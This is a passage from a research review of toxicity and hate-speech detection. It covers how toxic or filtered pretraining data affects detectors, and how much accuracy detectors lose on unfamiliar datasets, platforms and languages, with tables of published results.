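|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.7 | −2.1% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.3 | −5.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.1 | −6.2% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | −0.4 | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +4.2% |
| Biomedical articles | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2% |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0 | −1.2% |
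| "Social" | 1.2% | +0.1 | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6% |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The three largest losses come from removing web pages and books, which contain the most text that Perspective rates as toxic. These sources are also the most varied, and the models trained without them did worse at question answering too, so variety could explain the result just as well as toxicity.

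The "Social" row is very weak evidence about social media, because that group consists of chat logs from a software support channel, European Parliament proceedings, emails from Enron, posts from the technology site Hacker News, and subtitles.

Filtering for quality improved detection at least as much as the inverse toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Keeping only the 45.6% of C4 that it rated highest raised average AUROC from 88.8 to 90.3. (One caption in the paper describes this as a decrease, but the numbers and the main text show an increase.) Removing the highest-quality text instead lowered the average to 87.9. A developer who wants a better detector might do as well by choosing higher-quality text as by adding toxic text.

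### The trade-off with toxic generation

Pretraining text has a much larger effect on what a model writes than on what it can detect. To measure the effect on writing, Longpre and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations of the opening of each web text, and counted how often at least one continuation had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

With harmless openings, this happened 41.8% of the time for the model trained on all of C4. The figure was 34.8% with a filter at 0.7 and 19.8% with a filter at 0.3, but 49.6% with the inverse filter. Filtering at 0.7 cuts toxic continuations by about a sixth and lowers AUROC by 1.4 points, while filtering at 0.3 halves them and lowers AUROC by 4.6 points. The quality filters improved detection but also made toxic continuations more common.

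This trade-off matters much more to a company that builds a chatbot and a detector on the same base model than to someone who only wants a detector, since a fine-tuned classifier returns only a label.

Meta did not aggressively filter the pretraining data of *Llama 2* (2023). It argued that this may let people adapt the model to more tasks, including hate speech detection, and that it reduces the risk of accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data. This is the developer's rationale rather than the result of a controlled test.

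### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and kept the amount of C4 text constant. For each share, they trained two models with different seeds.

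To test detection, they prompted each model with four labelled examples and asked for a "yes" or "no" on texts from ToxiGen, without fine-tuning. They report that detection improves consistently as the share of 4chan text rises, but give the scores for each share only in a graph. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%.

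Li and colleagues measured how well toxic text can be separated from non-toxic text inside the models. For each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts ToxiGen's human labels from that head's output alone. The probes for the model with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than those for the model with none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. These appear to be percentage points. If so, the 4chan text raised average accuracy by about one point. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which suggests that a few heads had specialised in toxicity.

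The explanation that Li and colleagues favour is that a model has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent, so concepts must share directions, and rare concepts get the worst of it. They measure the entanglement of concept *i*, whose direction is the unit vector *v*ᵢ, by its closest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

When *N* concepts share *M* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). The toy model has 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, so the minimum is 0.43. Common concepts had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare ones started higher and fell towards that level as the researchers added more examples. By analogy, a model pretrained on more abusive text should represent toxicity more distinctly.

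A further test by Li and colleagues is less convincing. They trained probes on the Jigsaw comments and looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model pretrained without 4chan text and 11 for the model pretrained with it. But the first list also includes "Gay", and the second includes "Jew" and "Jews", so both directions may partly track mentions of groups, a familiar source of false alarms.

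Because the amount of C4 text stayed fixed, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues checked MMLU at equal numbers of tokens but describe no such check for detection. They also did not add ordinary forum posts as a control. In the Hindi and Marathi experiments by Gokhale and colleagues, the least hateful tweets were at least as useful as the most hateful ones, so some of the benefit of 4chan could come from its informal style.

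As in the C4 experiments, adding toxic text made the untreated model more toxic. When the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 10%, the toxicity of the model's output on ToxiGen prompts rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale. But the added text also made the toxicity easier to reduce. Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction while the model generated text. Even a weak shift lowered the score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model trained on C4 alone. Toxic text therefore helped much more with controlling the model's output than with the probes.

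### Pretraining on the comments themselves

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, varied the domain of the pretraining text instead of its toxicity. They either pretrained BERT from scratch on a dataset's unlabelled text or continued pretraining the standard BERT on it. They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. The table gives F1 for the toxic class in the longer training runs, averaged over those sample sizes and five seeds.

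| Pretraining text | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Books and Wikipedia (3.3 billion words) | 50.1 | 23.6 |
| Only the dataset's own text | 50.5 | 18.4 |
| Books and Wikipedia, then the dataset's own text | 54.7 | 25.9 |

For the Wikipedia comments, pretraining on 11 million words of in-domain text worked as well as pretraining on 3.3 billion words of books and encyclopedia articles. This was not true for Civil Comments, even though its in-domain text is nine times as large. Continued pretraining raised scores by 4.6 points on the Wikipedia comments and 2.3 points on Civil Comments. These gains are probably close to the maximum, since the classifiers were trained on few labels and the model's weights were kept fixed. The Civil Comments scores are also poor in absolute terms, because flagging every comment would give an F1 of about 15.

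Continued pretraining tended to help more when the pretraining text shared more words and phrases with the task (a rank correlation of 0.74 across seven corpora and nine tasks, most of them unrelated to toxicity). A developer building a detector for news comments should therefore probably collect news comments for pretraining, whether or not they are toxic.

### Using one detector to study another

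In the experiments on C4 and the Pile, "toxic" means whatever Perspective scores highly. Perspective was trained on online comments, and it scores a quarter of C4 above 0.5, which suggests that it flags many web pages most readers wouldn't call toxic. It also tends to miss some implicit abuse. The experiments therefore show the effect of removing text that Perspective flags, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of removing text that people would find toxic. Filtering with the obscenity list removed about as much of C4 as the 0.5 threshold did, and harmed detection about as much.

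The scores for toxic generation are circular because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the pretraining data and to grade the output. A model that had learned to write the kinds of abuse Perspective misses would therefore appear non-toxic. The detection scores avoid this circularity because the test-set labels don't come from Perspective. Li and colleagues chose toxic pretraining text by its source instead, but they also graded the output with Perspective. They treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, too. Longpre and colleagues' Perspective scores cast doubt on this, although they used a version of C4 without its usual obscenity filter.

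Research on detoxifying language models often has the problem of using the same detector or dataset to assess both the training data and the model's output. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) filtered training data for one of its baselines with Detoxify, the same detector it used for evaluation, and acknowledged that this was a best case for filtering. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used a separate BERT classifier for one of its filters so that Perspective would not both filter and evaluate, but its filter for pretraining data still relied on Perspective. Llama 2's developers measured the toxicity of their corpus with HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen, and also used ToxiGen to test the model's output.

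### Fine-tuning, larger models and unfamiliar datasets

Heavy fine-tuning does not seem to erase the effect. The differences in the table remained after each C4 and Pile model had processed 1.28 million labelled examples per dataset, counting repeats, which would be nearly five passes through all of ToxiGen. But no experiment has varied both the toxicity of the pretraining text and the amount of labelled data, so it's unclear how quickly the effect shrinks with more labelled data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it does shrink. Filtering kept knowledge related to biological threats out of a model even when someone later tried to train it back in, but filtering out toxic text does not appear to protect against toxic behaviour as lastingly.

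There is less evidence on model size, and it conflicts. The toxicity experiments above used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Simple probes on these models still distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the small gap closed as the models grew.

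Rathi and Radford doubt that filtered models' ability to spot medical text carries over to toxicity. A model pretrained with medical text filtered out can spot it because the words are unfamiliar, whereas a model trained on clean text has seen most of the words that people use in insults, only in other contexts. The medically filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, where the words in both are equally unfamiliar, and Rathi and Radford think that detecting toxicity is more like this harder task.

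They also ran a small test of how pretraining text affects a detector, using one that detects medical text instead of toxic text. Drawing half of the pretraining text from biomedical articles changed the detector's F1 from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Making the model nearly four times as large then raised the two scores to 0.856 and 0.894.

Other results suggest that larger models are more sensitive to their pretraining text. When Longpre and colleagues varied the year of the web crawl, each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.08 points for models with 20 million. Those tasks involved news, tweets and scientific papers, not toxicity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training can benefit even from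 text that developers would normally discard. If that includes toxic text, filtering it out could make a large model worse, but the study did not test toxicity detection.

Even the effects that remain credible despite these doubts are small compared with the transfer gap. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, that gap averaged 8 points of accuracy on the easier datasets and 24 on the harder ones. Accuracy and AUROC are different scales, but a change of one or two AUROC points is unlikely to close a gap that large.

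The comparison is also incomplete because Longpre and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only on the dataset used to fine-tune it. Toxic pretraining text might help more on an unfamiliar dataset, where the detector can rely less on its labelled examples. Fine-tuning each of the filtered models on one dataset and testing it on the other two would show whether this is true, and would need no new pretraining.

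## How much accuracy is lost on a dataset or platform the detector was not trained on?

A fine-tuned detector typically loses about 0.2 in macro-F1 on a dataset it was not trained on, often falling from about 0.8 to 0.6. The loss varies widely. Between some pairs of datasets it is close to zero, while a few detectors miss almost all the toxic text in a new dataset. Detectors can lose as much between two sets of tweets as between Twitter and another site, so a change of platform matters less than one might expect.

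### Four sets of tweets

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT on each of four tweet datasets and tested each model on all four. They held back 20% of each dataset for testing and reduced all labels to abusive or not abusive. The table gives macro-F1, with in-domain scores on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Share toxic | Waseem–Hovy | HSOL | Founta | OLID |
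|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy | 26% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HSOL | 83% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The four in-domain scores average 0.88 and the twelve cross-dataset scores average 0.70, so the transfer gap is 0.18. Every dataset appears equally often as a training set and as a test set, so differences in difficulty or prevalence between the test sets largely cancel out. The platform, language and model are the same throughout, so they can't explain the gap.

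The worst results come from the Waseem–Hovy set, which originally contained racist, sexist and other tweets. By 2019, only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still on Twitter, so a detector trained on what remained learned to recognise little besides sexism.

Swamy and colleagues also ran an OLID-trained detector on the whole of the other three datasets and reported how often it flagged tweets with each original label. Weighting those figures by the number of tweets gives its recall and false-positive rate:

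| Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| HSOL | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Waseem–Hovy | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The same detector is excellent on one set of tweets and poor on another. These rates don't depend on how common toxic tweets are, so the differences are real changes in how well the detector works.

Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of toxic examples transfer better, but their table supports this only weakly. Detectors trained on HSOL, which is 83% toxic, and OLID, which is 33% toxic, each average 0.76 on the other three datasets.

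In a larger study two years later, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained 1,698 binary classifiers on nine English datasets, using BERT, its compact variant ALBERT, and two simpler methods that don't use transformers. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better to other datasets than those trained on "hate speech".

Fortuna and colleagues then trained another model to predict how well each classifier would do from features of the classifier and the datasets. A classifier needed a good in-domain score to generalise well. The training and target categories mattered just as much, as did the share of words in the target dataset that were missing from the training dataset.

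### GenOffense

The GenOffense benchmark extends this kind of experiment to eight English datasets from six platforms. In *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification*, Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024) mapped every dataset's labels to OLID's two top-level classes, offensive and not offensive.

| Dataset | Source | Training texts | Toxic share of test set | What counts as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
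| HSOL | Twitter | 19,822 | 82% | hate speech or offensive language |
| HASOC | Twitter, Facebook | 5,604 | 35% | hateful or offensive posts |
| HatEval | Twitter | 9,000 | 42% | hate speech against migrants or women |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | 11,535 | 58% | hateful or offensive posts |
| Reddit set | Reddit | 8,285 | 20% | hate speech |
| OLID | Twitter | 13,240 | 27% | any offensive language, including swearing |
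| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia | 12,000 | 10% | toxic comments, insults, threats, obscenity |
| TRAC | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | 4,263 | 42% | open or covert aggression |

The mapping gives the labels the same names but doesn't make annotators' decisions consistent. A crude tweet that isn't hateful is labelled "offensive" under OLID's rule but "not offensive" if it comes from HatEval.

Dmonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on each training set and tested it on all eight test sets. They also trained one detector on all the datasets combined, and eight more that each left out a different dataset for testing. Each score is an average over three runs. The table gives macro-F1 for six of the datasets. The last column averages each detector's scores on all seven datasets it did not train on.

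| Trained on | HSOL | HatEval | HateXplain | Reddit | OLID | Wikipedia | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| HatEval | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| HateXplain | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Reddit | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| OLID | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
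| Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| All eight | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 | – |
| All except the test dataset | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 | – |
| Flagging nothing | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.47 | – |

In the full eight-by-eight matrix, detectors score an average of 0.80 on the dataset they were trained on (the diagonal) and 0.59 on the others (the remaining 56 cells). These averages, calculated from the published scores, give a transfer gap of 0.21. Without the detector trained on Reddit, the gap is 0.18, the same as among the four sets of tweets.

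Platform is a poor predictor of how well a detector transfers from one dataset to another. HSOL, HatEval and OLID all consist of tweets, but detectors trained on one of them average only 0.61 on the other two. Transfers in either direction between these three datasets and the Wikipedia comments average 0.71.

The share of toxic training examples does not predict transfer here either. Only 9% of the Wikipedia training comments are toxic, yet the detector trained on them is the second best on other datasets, ahead of the one trained on HSOL. The results agree better with Fortuna and colleagues, since the two best training sets define toxicity broadly and the two worst, HatEval and the Reddit set, cover only hate speech.

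A single BERT detector trained on labelled examples from all eight datasets averages 0.79, almost as high as the eight detectors trained on a single dataset each score on their own test sets.

Leaving the test dataset out of training lowers the average score to 0.59, the same as training on one unfamiliar dataset chosen at random. The score on HSOL is especially poor at 0.38, below the 0.45 that flagging every tweet would give. About 32% of that detector's training texts are toxic, compared with 82% of the HSOL test tweets.

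Dmonte and colleagues report that this leave-one-out training does worse than training on most single datasets. The comparison slightly favours the single datasets because each one's average includes its in-domain score, but five of the eight still do better without those scores. Training BERT on more texts from the same dataset didn't help on average either.

### Is Reddit the problem?

BERT trained on the Reddit set apparently flags almost nothing when tested on other datasets. Its 0.196 on HSOL is the worst score in the matrix, where a detector that flagged nothing would score about 0.15 by the formula given earlier. On OLID it scores 0.42, exactly what flagging nothing would give. On the remaining datasets it never scores more than 0.10 above what flagging nothing would give.

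Two results count against Dmonte and colleagues' explanation that detectors trained on the Reddit dataset transfer poorly because it is the only one in the benchmark from that platform. The Wikipedia dataset is also the only one from its site, but detectors trained on it transfer well. Transfer *to* Reddit isn't unusually hard either, since detectors trained on the other datasets average 0.57 on the Reddit test set, close to the overall cross-dataset average of 0.59.

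A difference in label definitions is a more plausible explanation. Only about 6% of HSOL's tweets are labelled "hate speech", and most of the others are labelled merely offensive. A detector that flagged every hateful tweet and nothing else would miss 93% of the tweets that GenOffense counts as toxic. Its macro-F1 would be 0.22, hardly better than the Reddit detector's 0.196. A detector could therefore apply the Reddit set's definition perfectly and still score poorly on HSOL.

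A narrow definition can't be the whole explanation, because HatEval also covers only hate speech, yet a detector trained on it scores 0.61 on HSOL. One difference is that 42% of HatEval's training texts are toxic, compared with 21% of the Reddit set's. A narrow definition combined with few toxic examples might make a detector flag too few texts. Resampling the Reddit training set until half of it is toxic would be a simple test of this.

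The choice of pretrained model also matters. After training on the same Reddit posts, fBERT, which had extra pretraining on offensive tweets, scores an F1 of 0.69 on the Wikipedia comments, compared with 0.50 for BERT. The benchmark reports only F1, so BERT's lower score may simply be due to an unsuitable threshold.

In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka (2023) trained classifiers on the internal vectors of LLaMA-7B and its chat-tuned relative Vicuna-7B. A classifier trained on Reddit posts had an F1 of 0.99 on Gab, and one trained on Gab posts had 0.95 on Reddit. These scores suggest that little accuracy is lost between platforms, but the Reddit posts appear to come from the same collection as GenOffense's, and the Gab posts come from the same source paper.

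These scores are too high to be reliable. Nasir and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models on 1,000 labelled examples from each of the nine datasets, including the supposedly unfamiliar one. They also describe giving the model an instruction, the text and an output field. If that field contained the correct label during testing, the model could have copied it. That would explain the F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 on OLID and related datasets, although Nasir and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included these datasets.

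### Does the choice of model change the gap?

Dmonte and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with HateBERT, fBERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Averaging the cells in the same way gives these macro-F1 scores:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-dataset | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| HateBERT | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
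| fBERT | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Moving from the LSTM to BERT leaves the gap unchanged but raises both averages by 0.08, so a better model still helps on unfamiliar data.

fBERT has a higher average than BERT-large over the 56 cross-dataset results, despite being a much smaller model. Nearly all of its lead comes from the detectors trained on HASOC and Reddit, and the two models are practically tied on the other six training sets. This complicates the claim by Dmonte and colleagues that HateBERT and fBERT don't outperform BERT on average, though the claim is true for most individual training sets and for training on all eight.

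Some individual cells also look wrong. HateBERT and fBERT, when trained on HateXplain, have scores that match to four decimal places on two test sets, which is probably a copying error. The LSTM trained on Reddit scores 0.81 on TRAC, well above the 0.69 of the LSTM trained on TRAC itself. The averages are more reliable than any one of these scores.

Dmonte and colleagues tested ready-made detectors too:

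| System | How they used it | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | flagged a text if any of six scores exceeded 0.5 | 0.71 |
| ToxicBERT, a Detoxify model | same rule | 0.69 |
| Davinci-003, an OpenAI model | prompt with a definition of offensive comments | 0.65 |
| Falcon-7B | same prompt | 0.65 |
| T0 | same prompt | 0.56 |
| HateBERT | compared the text's vector with those of the labels | 0.49 |
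| MPT-7B | same prompt | 0.43 |
| BERT | compared vectors | 0.36 |
| fBERT | compared vectors | 0.36 |

Comparing vectors without any fine-tuning is nearly useless. Flagging nothing would also average 0.36 on these test sets.

Perspective has the highest average score across the eight datasets, although it scores best on only three of them (the paper reports six). Perspective and ToxicBERT were trained mainly on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, so their scores of 0.92 and 0.96 on that dataset don't measure transfer. On the other seven, they average 0.67 and 0.65. BERT-large, fine-tuned on 12,000 Wikipedia comments, averages 0.64. Jigsaw's full training set has about 13 times as many comments, so the extra labels seem to have added little.

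A prompted model has no labelled training set of its own, so the fairest comparison is with a fine-tuned detector on unfamiliar data. Davinci-003 averages 0.65, above the 0.59 of a typical BERT detector on an unfamiliar dataset and about the same as the OLID-trained one. Even in 2022, when Davinci-003 was released, a developer with no labels from the target platform had little reason to prefer fine-tuning, except for its lower cost per text.

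### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat poor transfer as a typical weakness of these detectors. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work and describes this weakness as consistent across studies.

In November 2026, *PersonaHate* described more stable results from training on synthetic hate speech written in the voices of invented personas. After this training, DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder than BERT, had an F1 of 70.9% on HateXplain and 89.8% on a set of machine-written texts. Results 19 points apart aren't obviously stable. If HateXplain's offensive posts count as toxic, flagging every post would give an F1 of 74% for the toxic class.

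Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, report a much larger gap than GenOffense does. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on OLID and tested it on MLMA, a dataset of tweets in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, slightly worse than the 0.47 from flagging every tweet. It was 0.07 lower on the French part than on the English part, and 0.18 lower on the Arabic part, so the change of dataset mattered more than the change of language.

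Ren and colleagues attribute the English macro-F1 loss of 0.364 mainly to different annotation standards, but about half of it comes from the higher share of toxic texts in MLMA. In the English part of MLMA, 88% of texts are toxic, compared with 28% of the OLID test tweets. On OLID, the detector had a recall of 0.68, and its macro-F1 implies a false-positive rate of about 0.10. With the same rates on MLMA, its macro-F1 would be 0.61. The remaining loss of 0.18 is an ordinary transfer gap.

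In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) found failures in Portuguese that prevalence can't explain. They used GPT-4o mini to write over 50,000 sentences, most of them about nine minority groups. Many of the toxic sentences are polite in tone, such as one asking whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" complicates their search for acceptance. Human annotators then labelled the 5,208 test sentences without seeing the automatic labels, and this changed about 6% of the labels.

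Brito and colleagues fine-tuned BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, on this dataset and on three social-media datasets. Each cell gives macro-F1, then recall.

| Tested on | Trained on ToLD-BR (Twitter) | Trained on HateBR (Instagram) | Trained on OLID-BR (social media) | Trained on ToxSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.17 |
| HateBR | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.46 / 0.51 |
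| OLID-BR | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| ToxiGen, translated | 0.41 / 0.09 | 0.46 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
| ToxSyn | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.37 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

The detector trained on ToLD-BR found only 10 of the 2,472 toxic ToxSyn sentences. Its macro-F1 was 0.35, about what a detector that flags nothing would score.

The other two social-media detectors may be even worse in practice. If the published figures are right, they catch about a fifth of the toxic sentences, and their macro-F1 scores imply that they also flag about 40% of the harmless ones, most of which are about minorities.

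The average transfer gap among the three social-media datasets is only 0.11, although the posts come from different platforms. The average gap from social media to ToxSyn is 0.44, but ToxSyn differs in topic, style, label definition and author (a language model rather than people). The translated ToxiGen sentences are also machine-written and about minorities, which may be why the detector trained on ToxSyn does fairly well on them. Brito and colleagues conclude that insults on social media and hostility towards minorities are effectively different tasks. Their results fit that view, but a test on human-written text about minorities would be more convincing.

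### Comparing a new dataset with a new language

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, give another way to judge the size of the gap. They fine-tuned models on hate speech in 14 languages and tested each detector on all 14. Each language has one dataset, so the within-language scores are in-domain and can't show how well a detector performs on a second dataset in the same language.

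Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B has high in-domain scores, with a macro-F1 between 0.75 and 0.96 and an average of 0.85. GPT-4o averages 0.65 with a zero-shot prompt. In English, the fine-tuned model scores 0.96, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for a prompted Gemma-4-4B, a small open model from Google. The English posts come from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, so one detector can apparently cover several platforms when its training set does, although the study doesn't give separate scores for each platform.

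Versions of Gemma-4-4B fine-tuned on English, Spanish, French or German score 0.95 on average in their own language and 0.77 in the other three. This 0.18 gap matches the one between sets of English tweets in 2019, so moving to a different dataset in the same language can lower the score as much as moving to a related language. The comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ. Over all 14 languages, the gap is 0.33, and the average cross-language score of 0.55 is close to that of random guessing on the test sets, most of which are about half hateful.

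Bokaei and colleagues also read examples that detectors classified correctly or incorrectly after transfer. The detectors often recognised open slurs and threats, even between unrelated languages, but usually missed sarcasm and historical references. For example, a detector trained on Urdu missed sarcastic Bengali posts that the Bengali detector caught. This pattern comes from reading examples by hand, and only some of the datasets label implicit hate, but it matches the Portuguese detectors' failure on politely worded prejudice.

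Even these recent studies don't define the positive class the same way. Bokaei and colleagues count only hate speech as positive and treat merely offensive posts as negative. Dang and colleagues merge offensive posts into the hateful class and warn that this simplification affects comparisons between datasets. Flagging the same offensive post could therefore count as correct in one 2026 study and as a false alarm in the other.

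## Why do detectors fail on unfamiliar datasets, and what narrows the gap?

Detectors seem to fail on unfamiliar datasets mainly because annotators differ on what counts as abuse, and because detectors learn which words go with abuse in one particular dataset. A change of topic usually reduces performance less. The best-tested remedy is to train on several datasets together. This produces a detector that works on all of them, but it helps much less on a dataset that wasn't used in training.

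### Different labels for similar texts

*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) gives an example of conflicting labels in two tweet datasets, Founta and HSOL. One tweet in Founta uses the n-word in its reclaimed sense, and annotators labelled it hateful. HSOL's annotators consistently labelled similar uses offensive but not hateful, perhaps because they were instructed not to judge by words alone.

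OLID and AbusEval label the same tweets differently, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. AbusEval's annotators labelled only 2,927 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets as abusive. In the HateBERT experiments by Caselli and colleagues, training BERT on AbusEval's labels instead of OLID's lowered its macro-F1 on OLID by 0.09, but training it on OLID's labels instead of AbusEval's did not lower its macro-F1 on AbusEval. A difference in definition can therefore account for about half of a typical transfer gap or for none of it, depending on which definition the detector learned.

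Most studies merge all toxic labels into one class before they compare datasets. Three studies that used HSOL and Founta give a rough idea of how merging affects the gap. Yin and Zubiaga kept hateful, offensive and normal tweets apart, whereas Swamy and colleagues merged the hateful and offensive ones. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) dropped the offensive tweets. The table shows averages across the two datasets.

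| Classes | Study and model | In-domain macro-F1 | Cross-dataset macro-F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive, normal | Yin and Zubiaga, BERT | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Hateful or offensive, normal | Swamy and colleagues, BERT | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Hateful, normal | Bourgeade and colleagues, T5 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

Merging hateful and offensive tweets into one class seems to shrink the gap by about a third, since detectors are no longer penalised for confusing the two. Part of the difference comes from the metric, because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three balanced classes and 0.5 with two. The studies also split the data differently.

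Merging datasets can't supply labels that annotators never gave. Some datasets cover only misogyny, for example, so a racist tweet in them counts as normal, and a detector trained on them learns to classify racist tweets as normal.

### Reliance on keywords

Yin and Zubiaga counted how many tweets in three datasets contain at least one word from a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. We can use their counts to calculate how well a detector would identify toxic (here, abusive or offensive) tweets if it only looked for these words.

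| Dataset | Tweets with a listed word | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 99% | 100% | 96% | 0.91 |
| Founta | 32% | 82% | 8% | 0.83 |
| AbusEval | 15% | 32% | 6% | 0.44 |

A third of the tweets are toxic in both Founta and AbusEval, so prevalence does not explain the difference in F1 between them. A detector that learned this rule from Founta would score very well on Founta but miss two thirds of the toxic tweets in AbusEval. On HSOL the rule has an F1 of 0.91, but it is nearly worthless because flagging every tweet would score the same.

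Real detectors are less crude but make similar mistakes. Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and looked separately at tweets with and without listed words. All three detectors tended to label toxic tweets without listed words as normal. Less often, they flagged harmless tweets that contained listed words. The detector trained on HSOL raised the fewest of these false alarms, probably because HSOL has 3,992 harmless tweets with listed words. Abuse without listed words was especially hard to recognise in an unfamiliar dataset.

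This pattern is consistent with detectors relying on keywords but doesn't prove that they do, because abuse without slurs may be harder for any detector to recognise.

Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, tested the idea more directly. Their detectors had to mark the toxic words in a text instead of judging the whole text. They used posts from HateXplain and a set of Civil Comments in which annotators had marked toxic passages, and they compared three approaches:

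- BERT, fine-tuned to label each token as inside or outside a toxic passage.
- A word list learned from the training data. A word's toxicity is the number of times it occurs inside a marked passage divided by the number of times it occurs at all, and the list keeps words above a threshold.
- Ready-made lists of abusive words, which need no training data.

The scores are F1 over characters, on texts already known to be toxic.

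| Method | HateXplain, in-domain | HateXplain, after training on Civil Comments | Civil Comments, in-domain | Civil Comments, after training on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Learned word list | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Ready-made list by Wiegand and colleagues, short | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same list, expanded | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

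BERT is far ahead on the dataset it was trained on, but both versions of the ready-made word list beat it on an unfamiliar one. The learned list does worst of all there. The problem is therefore learning the list from one dataset, not using a word list in itself, because the words that annotators marked in one dataset are often not the ones that matter in another.

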